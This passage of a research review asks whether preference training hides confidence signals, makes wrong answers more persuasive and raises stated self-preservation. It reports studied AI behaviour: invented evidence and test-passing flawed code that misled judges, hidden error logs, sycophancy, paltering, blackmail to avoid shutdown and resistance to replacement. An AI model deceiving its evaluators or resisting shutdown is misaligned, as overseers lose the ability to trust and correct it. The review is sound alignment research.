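The last of these studies found that confidence was easiest to read in the middle layers and that calibration often got worse in the final ones. Xi and colleagues also found the best readings about 60% to 65% of the way through the model. The signal seems to degrade between those layers and the output. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of internal components that may be a cause, because they raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components improved calibration considerably.

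A probe's success does not prove that the model uses this information. The probe might also learn which questions are hard for any model, rather than which ones this particular model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this in a related experiment by training whole models to predict whether they could answer a question. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, so much of what such predictors learn is probably general question difficulty.

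### Whether assistant training opened the gap

If RLHF hid the information, a base model's stated confidence should reflect its hidden states more closely than an assistant's does. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that stated confidence and hidden states were already disconnected in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. One direction in the hidden states tracked how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second direction tracked the confidence it stated. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers compared sets of ten directions instead of single ones, the sets were about as far apart as randomly chosen sets.

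Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poorly calibrated because the model fails to read out information it already has. They found the separation in a base model, so human feedback can't be its original cause. This fits the results for MMLU, where base models also did much worse with percentages than with token probabilities. It also limits how much the distortion view can explain by preference training, since part of the information was already missing from stated confidence before that training.

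They also tested what survives assistant training. From each of three base models, they extracted the direction associated with high stated confidence, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states of the corresponding assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, this moved average stated confidence from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistants are overconfident because they report their internal signal poorly, not because training removed it. But the direction controls the number the model states, so the experiment shows that this control survives training without showing whether the information about accuracy does.

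Du, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in, using a model's hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained one probe on the base model and others on an instruction-tuned version and on Meta's finished assistant. The base model's probe worked about as well on the tuned models as their own probes did, with accuracy between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher across six sets of statements. If training had erased or reorganised the model's internal representation of truth, the base model's probe should have failed on the tuned models.

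The main weakness of this evidence is that classifying clear statements as true or false differs from estimating how likely one's own answer is to be right. A model could still distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" but no longer distinguish the obscure dates it has learned from those it is guessing. The instruction-tuned version and the finished assistant also came from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

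Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons cause the change in confidence. These neurons make a model's probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order, much as temperature does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons don't explain the change. Training could still have an effect like a change in temperature, because the researchers compared the neurons' weights but not how strongly the neurons were active, and other parts of the network could also sharpen probabilities.

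### The result that would decide it

The decisive measurement would be the AUC of a new probe at each stage of training. Researchers would ask a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its preference-trained version the same questions, and train a separate probe on each model to predict whether that model's answers are right. They would also record the AUC and ECE of each model's token, sampled and stated confidence.

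If preference training erases information, the AUC of both the probe and the model's outputs should fall. If it hides the information, the probe's AUC should hold steady while the outputs get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If it only rescales confidence, the outputs should keep their AUC too, and temperature scaling or a similar conversion should restore their calibration. The result could differ between the three kinds of confidence, since stated confidence seems poorly connected to the model's internal information even before preference training.

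Training changes both a model's accuracy and the set of answers a probe has to classify, so the comparison should include questions on which all three versions are equally accurate. Testing how well a probe predicts one model's accuracy from another model's hidden states would show how much of a probe's success comes from the general difficulty of the questions. Showing that the information was erased would be harder than showing that it survived, which only takes a linear probe that still works. If the probe fails, the model may have stored the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect, so researchers would need to try more flexible probes before concluding that it was gone.

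None of these studies makes this comparison for a model's own answers. *Wired for Overconfidence* suggests comparing pretrained, instruction-tuned and RLHF checkpoints as a natural next step. Researchers could use the public Tülu 3 checkpoints, in which Huang and colleagues counted confident errors, to make the comparison for SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, but not for RLHF with a separate reward model.

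## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

Critics of preference training often treat three claims as one: that it makes a model give more wrong answers, makes the model more confident in them, and makes people more likely to accept them. Calibration results don't address the third claim because they don't measure whether people believe what a model writes.

A model's accuracy and the persuasiveness of its wrong answers can change independently. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and readers accept 16 of the wrong answers, or 40%. If training raised the errors to 50 and readers accepted 20, the model would be less accurate, but its wrong answers would be no more convincing because readers would still accept 40% of them. If the model still made 40 errors but readers accepted 26, or 65%, its wrong answers would be more convincing with no loss of accuracy.

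Huang and colleagues counted confident errors, and Leng and colleagues collected confidence ratings. These results are evidence about how sure a model is, but neither group asked people whether they believed the answers. Other studies have tested whether answers are accurate and whether people accept them.

### Whether answers become less accurate

In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2025), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju tested three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B before and after preference training. They used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They first trained each model with SFT on the answers that raters chose, then trained one version of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO.

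The truthfulness test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, in a multiple-choice form with four or five options. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both algorithms. This is probably a relative fall, such as from 40% to 30%, because the paper's other percentages are relative. For example, its 31% improvement on a test of moral judgement refers to a fall in the average error rate from 56.8% to about 39%.

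SFT caused most of the fall in accuracy by training the models to imitate the chosen answers, before PPO or DPO compared those answers with the rejected ones. This supports the view that imitation causes much of the loss in truthfulness, though the imitated text came from a preference dataset.

Li and colleagues blame the data, since general-purpose preference datasets are not designed to reward truthfulness. To test this, they estimated how much each training example contributed to the change in each property they measured. They did so by approximating how a model's loss on test examples would change if that training example had slightly more weight. For examples that looked harmful to the researchers, the scores mostly matched their expectations. But they did not retrain a model without those examples or try a different preference dataset, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. GPT-4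 improved on the same test after RLHF, so preference training does not always have this effect.

### Whether people accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested human acceptance directly. It compared models just before and just after PPO, which separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier SFT.

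The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced the four options to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, based on Llama-2-7B, had to pick an option and argue for it. The researchers ran PPO with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

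The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, and a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs mostly by running a couple of simple tests. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.63 between two human judges. This run is closer to RLVR with a weak checking program than to RLHF, because the training used no human preferences.

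The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The judges were not told which model had written each answer. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, but at 250 words a minute they could have read only about a fifth of it. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows the results in percentages. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

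| Training reward | Rise in answers approved | Judges' errors before | Judges' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| APPS, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

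The models' accuracy barely changed, but judges accepted far more of their wrong answers. The share they accepted rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. In the first row, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. On APPS, approvals and judging errors rose by almost the same amount, so if accuracy stayed exactly the same, nearly all of the additional approvals went to wrong programs.

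Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the reward, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. The judges also did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not PPO itself, caused most of the effect.

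The judges also reported their confidence, and on QuALITY they accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence more often after the model was trained with PPO. These ratings are weak evidence, because the pay scheme encouraged the judges to overstate their confidence. Programmers who claimed certainty earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, so a programmer who was completely unsure would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty but only $2 by admitting to being unsure.

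### How the wrong answers persuaded people

On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after PPO, but before PPO this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After PPO, the invented evidence was more believable and included made-up statistics, and the model selected quotations that favoured its answer. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before PPO, it might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

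On APPS, wrong programs written after PPO often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while wrong programs from before PPO usually failed the first. In one example, the program written after PPO passed every test the judge tried, but it passed 26.8% of the problem's full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the program from before PPO. Programs written after PPO also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code.

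PPO makes programs that pass simple tests more common, because they get the reward whether or not they handle harder inputs. The model doesn't need to plan a deception for any of this to happen.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had done this with "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared a model's activations when it affirmed and when it denied being a helpful AI, then used the difference to score its programs. The scores separated good programs from bad ones with an AUC of 0.993. An improved version of the method did little better than chance on the PPO model.

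A sleeper agent has learned two behaviors and must represent which one the prompt calls for, whereas the PPO model has no trigger and may not represent its program as flawed. The probe Xi and colleagues trained was also poor at identifying individual mistakes.

### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and give the most detailed criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but don't think this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

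Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut each QuALITY passage to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually could not work out the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so they could not check quotations against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the language model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. On APPS, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

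They then retrained with the Chatbot Arena-style reward, giving both the language model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to Llama-3.1-8B, told it to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The missing passage cannot fully explain the original problem, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the problem entirely to it. When they removed the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell, so the new model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference. Access to the passage still accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy.

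They tested whether the model gives fewer wrong answers but did not repeat the human study, so their results don't show whether people accept more of the wrong answers that remain. Both could happen at once. Suppose errors fell from 51% to 28% of answers, as in their experiment, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would be misled slightly less often, even though each mistake would be much harder to catch.

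In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers defend the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argue that people with limited time cannot check a long passage, so a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates a realistic weakness. They add that popular training software also truncates text, that smaller companies may not be able to afford long inputs, and that nobody prompted or trained the models to deceive.

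The reply is more convincing about the researchers' intentions than about the realism of their setup. They did not reward deception directly, but the paper describes a standard RLHF pipeline without mentioning that the reward models never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier debate experiments, which the reply cites as precedent, had help such as a tool for verifying quotations. A comment on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the critique's LessWrong version, notes that later papers had cited the study as a natural example of misalignment.

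The human results are therefore good evidence about what happens when the reward does not depend on whether evidence is true or invented, but much weaker evidence about RLHF in which raters and reward models can check the facts. To settle this, researchers would need to repeat the human study with the retrained model, using questions it got wrong both before and after PPO.

### When raters see only part of what happened

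*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in theory when raters have incomplete information. In its model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened and bases the score on the average value of the outcomes that seem possible. RLHF then favours the behaviour with the highest estimated value, even if another would lead to a better outcome.

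One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it. Not trying is worth 0. The rater sees only a log, which is empty if the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

Logging errors honestly is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point on average, and hiding them is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. If the rater thinks an empty log has a probability h of concealing a failure, the rater estimates the log's value at −6h and the value of hiding errors at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6h = 3 − 3h.

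| What the assistant does | True average value | Rater's estimate if h = 0.1 | Rater's estimate if h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Does not install | 0 | −0.6 | −4.8 |

If the rater is trusting, hiding errors is the best strategy and scores 1.7 points more than logging them. At β = 0.5, the policy that maximizes the KL objective has odds of hiding errors rather than logging them that are e^3.4, or about 30, times the reference policy's. Honest logging scores higher only if the rater suspects a hidden failure behind more than two thirds of empty logs.

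Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy (the model's way of choosing actions) meets their definition if, compared with the truly best policy, it makes raters overestimate results more and gets a higher score from them. The model need not intend anything or understand what raters believe.

Suspicious raters create a different problem, which the paper calls overjustification. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 5 points to the user and one with pages of unwanted detail is worth 4. If the rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a quiet log means nothing happened, the rater's estimate of the quiet installation's value falls to 2. The assistant then scores higher by printing the detail, even though this leaves the user 1 point worse off. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, compares deceptive inflation to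 a child sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification is like the child carrying a broom through the living room so that his parents see him working.

The main theorem states that if the policy that looks best to raters is not truly best, and the truly best one does not look best, the first must show at least one of these two faults. For any policy,

average estimate − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

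The policy that looks best has a higher estimated value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so its estimate minus its true value is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the policy that looks best must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation combined with a higher estimate is called deceptive inflation. Less underestimation combined with a lower true value is called overjustification.

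The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation and raters whose choices follow their estimates in a regular way. It also assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The paper extends the argument to DPO. It doesn't predict the size of either fault, which could be small with only a little training or a strong KL penalty.

A better model of what raters can see may help. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, successful installations looked the same to raters whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons could reveal how raters valued the difference.

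The theory fits the QuALITY experiment well. A reward model without access to the passage can score a quotation only by how plausible it looks, so training provides no incentive to use real quotations rather than convincing fakes.

### An assistant in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in a similar situation before and after RLHF. In a simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who can see only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

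| What the assistant had been told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the assistant made far more false or unsupported claims, but its answers satisfied evaluators more, and over 80% got the top satisfaction rating. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of its answers as a measure of its beliefs. This measure changed less than the model's claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it. This agrees with the evidence that assistant training can leave a model's information intact while changing what it writes.

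The paper also measures which kinds of misleading statements led to poor purchases. The estimated harm from paltering, which is making true statements that leave out something important, nearly doubled after RLHF and became larger than the harm from unverified claims. Checking each sentence for accuracy would miss paltering.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 scenarios involving 100 other kinds of assistant, each type of misleading language became 8 to 10 points more common, compared with a 57.8-point rise in paltering in the shop. The labels are also uncertain because human annotators barely agreed on what counted as misleading language. However, the AI judge matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases.

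Neither this follow-up nor the re-run by Chandna and colleagues compared a model released in 2025 or 2026 before and after RLHF. Liang and colleagues tested several commercial assistants, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only as finished products, so their results can't show whether preference training makes current assistants' mistakes more convincing.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

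One commercial case involves ratings from users instead of hired raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought the changes together might have caused the sycophancy. The case is therefore evidence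 that user ratings can strengthen sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. If a model gets better ratings by pleasing its raters, a test that asks similar people whether they like it will tend to count sycophancy as an improvement.

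Chandna and colleagues distinguish this kind of feedback from the annotators' judgements used in ordinary RLHF. An annotator can have instructions, time and reference material. A user who asks whether to quit a job has a personal stake in the answer and usually rates it before knowing how the decision turns out. Training on user ratings may therefore reward pleasing answers more strongly. The episode shows that the model became more agreeable, but OpenAI did not publish measurements of how many false statements users accepted, so we can't tell from it whether the model's factual errors became more convincing.

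## Whether preference training makes models state goals nobody asked for

The best-known claim about RLHF and subgoals is that RLHF makes models more likely to choose answers expressing a wish to avoid shutdown or gain resources. Raters and users can reward an answer for pleasing them, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests, but it is less obvious why their approval would lead an assistant to say that it doesn't want to be switched off.

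The claim goes back to a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which tested models on questions that language models had written. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes the study's "survival instinct" questions. Each presents a scenario about shutdown or deployment and offers two options, one of which favours self-preservation. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option, so random guessing scores about 50%.

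Later accounts of the study attribute less to RLHF than the popular claim does. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that models preferred to avoid shutdown more often after more RLHF, whereas larger models more strongly preferred to keep their current goals. Its summary mentions no effect of RLHF on the desire for resources.

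### What the models chose before any RLHF

Commentators on the study pointed out that some of the tendency existed before RLHF. At zero RLHF steps, Anthropic's two largest models, with 22 and 52 billion parameters, already chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time, while the smaller ones stayed close to 50%. RLHF could therefore have caused only the increase after that point.

A score of 60% may also reflect a very weak preference. One of the study's authors said in an online discussion that the paper's sycophancy scores count the questions on which the model gave the sycophantic answer the higher probability, however small the margin. If the shutdown scores work the same way, a model would score 60% by giving the self-preserving answer a probability of 0.55 on 60 out of 100 questions and 0.45 on the other 40. Its average probability for that answer would be only 0.51.

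If training then multiplied all the log-odds by 10, the two probabilities would become 0.88 and 0.12. The average would rise to 0.58, but the score would stay at 60% because the model's preferred answer to each question wouldn't change. The sharpening of probabilities that often accompanies preference training therefore can't raise this kind of score, which rises only if the model switches some of its answers.

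The sycophancy results led to a second dispute. In the 2022 study, larger models agreed with the user's stated opinion far more often than smaller ones, and the number of RLHF steps made little difference. In 2023, a commentator ran one of the study's sycophancy tests on OpenAI's models and found that larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. Counting answers the way Anthropic did made little difference. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

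Two of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. This suggests that tuning, not pretraining, made OpenAI's models agree with users, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on data that included model answers people had rated highly, so human approval may have shaped it without a reward model or PPO. The replication gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic's zero-step results hold for other base models, but it tested only opinions about language research, so it isn't evidence about shutdown.

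One commenter suggested that Anthropic's zero-step model was not a plain base model. In related work, Anthropic had first trained models to behave as though their prompt contained 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. If the zero-step model had been through this stage, the 60% could come from early assistant training, and a plain base model might score 50%. Assistant training as a whole would then have a larger effect than the chart shows, but the increase during RLHF would stay the same. The commenter also noted that the 2022 paper calls the zero-step models pretrained language models, which is evidence against the suggestion.

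### A newer test of the same opinion questions

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using the opinion questions from the 2022 study. The models wrote their answers, and a language model judged whether each one matched the user's view. The table shows how often the answers matched. The preference stage used DPO or a close variant, and the final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were also trained with RLVR.

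| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

These base models were much more sycophantic than OpenAI's. Yang and colleagues discarded answers that took no clear side, which may explain some of the difference. Newer base models may also have been trained on many conversations in which a chatbot agrees with its user.

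The paper argues that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because across three benchmarks the SFT models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the preference-trained ones. That ratio understates the effect of the later stages, since it includes sycophancy already present in the base model. SFT accounts for all of SmolLM3's increase over its base model and 59% of Tülu 3's, but only 37% of Olmo 3's. For Olmo 3, DPO added 2 points and RLVR added 12. Preference training had its largest effect in Tülu 3, where it added 7 points of the 21-point increase.

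Whether base models are more sycophantic than assistants depends on the test. When a simulated user disputed a correct answer to a mathematics or medical question, the three base models in the same study gave in more often than the finished assistants. But *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that most base models resisted unethical views for longer than their instruction-tuned versions. On average, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B resisted for 1.77 turns out of 5, and the tuned version for 1.32.

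These results show that a single model with zero RLHF steps is a poor guide to base models in general, and that supervised fine-tuning can cause a change that people attribute to RLHF. But they concern sycophancy, which is not a subgoal, and they do not show what happens to answers about shutdown.

### Playing an AI character from the training text

Models may give self-preserving answers because they are imitating science fiction robots that plead not to be switched off. Larger models imitate text better, which would explain why only Anthropic's largest models leaned towards self-preservation before any RLHF. On this view, assistant training encourages such answers by making the model speak more consistently as an AI, even if it doesn't reward any statement about survival.

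If this is right, different stories should lead to different behaviour. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes a May 2026 study in which Anthropic trained Claude on examples of AI safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. In a test where a model could blackmail an executive to prevent its shutdown, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Both were used together, so the result can't show how much the stories contributed.

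Assigned roles also have a large effect on what models recommend. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another. The new system was better on average, by up to 5 percentage points on standard benchmarks. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that system's role and installing the new one when it was in the replacement's role.

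Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40% of the scenarios. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Migliarini and colleagues call this a self-preservation bias, but a model that argued for whichever role the prompt assigned would give the same answers. Small changes to the prompt also changed the rate. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, it fell from 77% to 68% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned a competitor.

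The researchers also had models judge the same scenarios as outside observers. In the models with the highest rates, the replacement's recommendations usually agreed with the observer's, while those of the system facing replacement often did not. Playing both parts equally well would not fully explain this difference. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to being replaced, which is also the behavior that models would learn from fiction.

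### Staying on to finish the task

Another explanation is that the model infers that it can't complete its task if someone switches it off. Chin traces this argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and to later work by Nick Bostrom. It is called instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same useful subgoals. For a chess program whose only goal is to win, avoiding being turned off during a game serves that goal, even if the program has no feelings about its own existence.

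This explanation doesn't fit multiple-choice questionnaires well. Many questions about shutdown include no task for the model to protect, and reading the answer from the probabilities of "A" and "B" doesn't let the model reason in writing. Preference training could still have taught a model that a helpful assistant must keep running, and the model could apply this without writing it out. If so, the effect should be stronger when the prompt includes unfinished work and weaker when another system can finish it.

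The replacement scenarios partly test the last prediction. If a model's only goal is to get the work done, it should accept a successor that does the work better, unless switching is costly. Many of the 23 models did not. They cited integration costs and operational risks when playing the old system, but dismissed the same costs when playing the new one. This looks more like defending an assigned role than reasoning about how to finish a task.

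More reasoning also made the models less self-preserving. Qwen3-8B reversed itself in 86% of scenarios with reasoning off and 42% with it on. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did so in 70% at low reasoning effort and 38% at high effort. If deliberate reasoning about staying on caused the bias, we might expect more reasoning to raise these rates.

However, reasoning can also help a model recognise a test. Adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33% to 20%, but had little effect on the version without extended reasoning. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models fitting their answers to what testers seem to expect.

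### A trait rewarded along with good answers

The remaining explanation depends least on what the model understands. Raters choose the better of two answers but don't record why. If answers with some trait tend to be better for other reasons, they will win more than half of their comparisons, and the reward model may learn to reward the trait even though no rater wanted it.

Suppose raters care only about quality, and that 80% of answers with the trait are good, compared with 34% of answers without it. When one answer in a pair is good and the other is not, the good one wins, and otherwise the raters choose at random. An answer with the trait then beats one without it with probability

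0.80 × 0.66 + ½(0.80 × 0.34 + 0.20 × 0.66) = 0.73.

If the reward model learns to score the trait itself, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point. At the optimum of the KL objective with β = 0.5, that point multiplies the odds of the trait by e², or about 7.39. If 20% of the model's answers had the trait before training, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so about 65% have it afterwards.

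A reward model that scored quality perfectly would cause a smaller rise. Before training, 16% of all answers are good and have the trait, and 27.2% are good and lack it. If training removed every bad answer and kept the good ones in the same proportions, the share with the trait would be 16/43.2, or 37%. Selecting good answers therefore accounts for the rise from 20% to 37%, and any further rise comes from the reward model scoring the trait itself as quality.

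Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that optimising a learned reward can amplify traits that accompany good answers, including self-preservation.

This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in ordinary RLHF. For that, self-preserving statements would have to correlate with answer quality in real preference data, and it isn't clear why they would. Perhaps raters like warm, personal answers, and those more often include lines such as "I hope I can keep helping you". The effect also depends on how common the trait is before training. If 1% of answers had it, the same reward and β would raise the share to only 7%.

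Developers could check this explanation without training another model by counting self-preserving statements in the chosen and rejected answers, then repeating the count for pairs of equal quality. If the statements were more common in chosen answers overall but not in the equal-quality pairs, raters would be rewarding them by accident. If the difference remained in those pairs, raters might like the statements themselves.

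The three explanations can also combine. Pretraining could supply the character, SFT could make the model adopt it, and preference training could reinforce it because the character's answers happen to be good.

### One model at each stage of training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used InstrumentalEval to test Olmo-3-7B-Think after SFT, after DPO and at 14 points in RLVR. This is the comparison needed to test the causal claim, although it starts from an SFT checkpoint rather than a base model. Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to study whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals.

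InstrumentalEval tests models with 76 tasks on avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems, copying themselves, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons and deceiving others. GPT-4o scores each written response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour being tested, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental.

The second column of the table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o labeled as instrumental. The third shows how often a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o, and the last shows how often it would have agreed if it had labeled every response as not instrumental.

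| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | Agreement with second judge | Agreement if second judge counted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

By GPT-4o's scoring, DPO raised the share of tasks with instrumental responses by 13 percentage points. This is the most direct recent evidence that preference training makes stated subgoals more common, but it is weak. Eighteen tasks changed from not instrumental to instrumental, and 8 changed the other way. If DPO had no effect and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Olmo 3's preference data also came mostly from a heuristic and an AI judge, so even a real effect wouldn't show what human raters reward.

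The rate peaked early in RLVR and then fell well below the SFT level. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it was 35.5% after SFT and 22.4% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may narrow what a model writes, since solving a mathematics problem gives it little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown. The researchers also stopped each response at 1,024 tokens, which could have contributed because a reasoning model can use that many before it reaches its answer. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their responses would have been cut off before the model stated what it would do.

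The second judge, Gemini, is a bigger problem. The paper describes the judges' average agreement of 69% as moderate, but the agreement figures are close to what we would see if Gemini had counted almost nothing as instrumental at any stage. For both the SFT and the final model, the average difference between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given every response a 0. Either Gemini found almost none of the behaviour that GPT-4o found, or its scoring went wrong. The evidence for the rise and fall therefore comes from GPT-4o alone.

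### When a question counts as seeking resources

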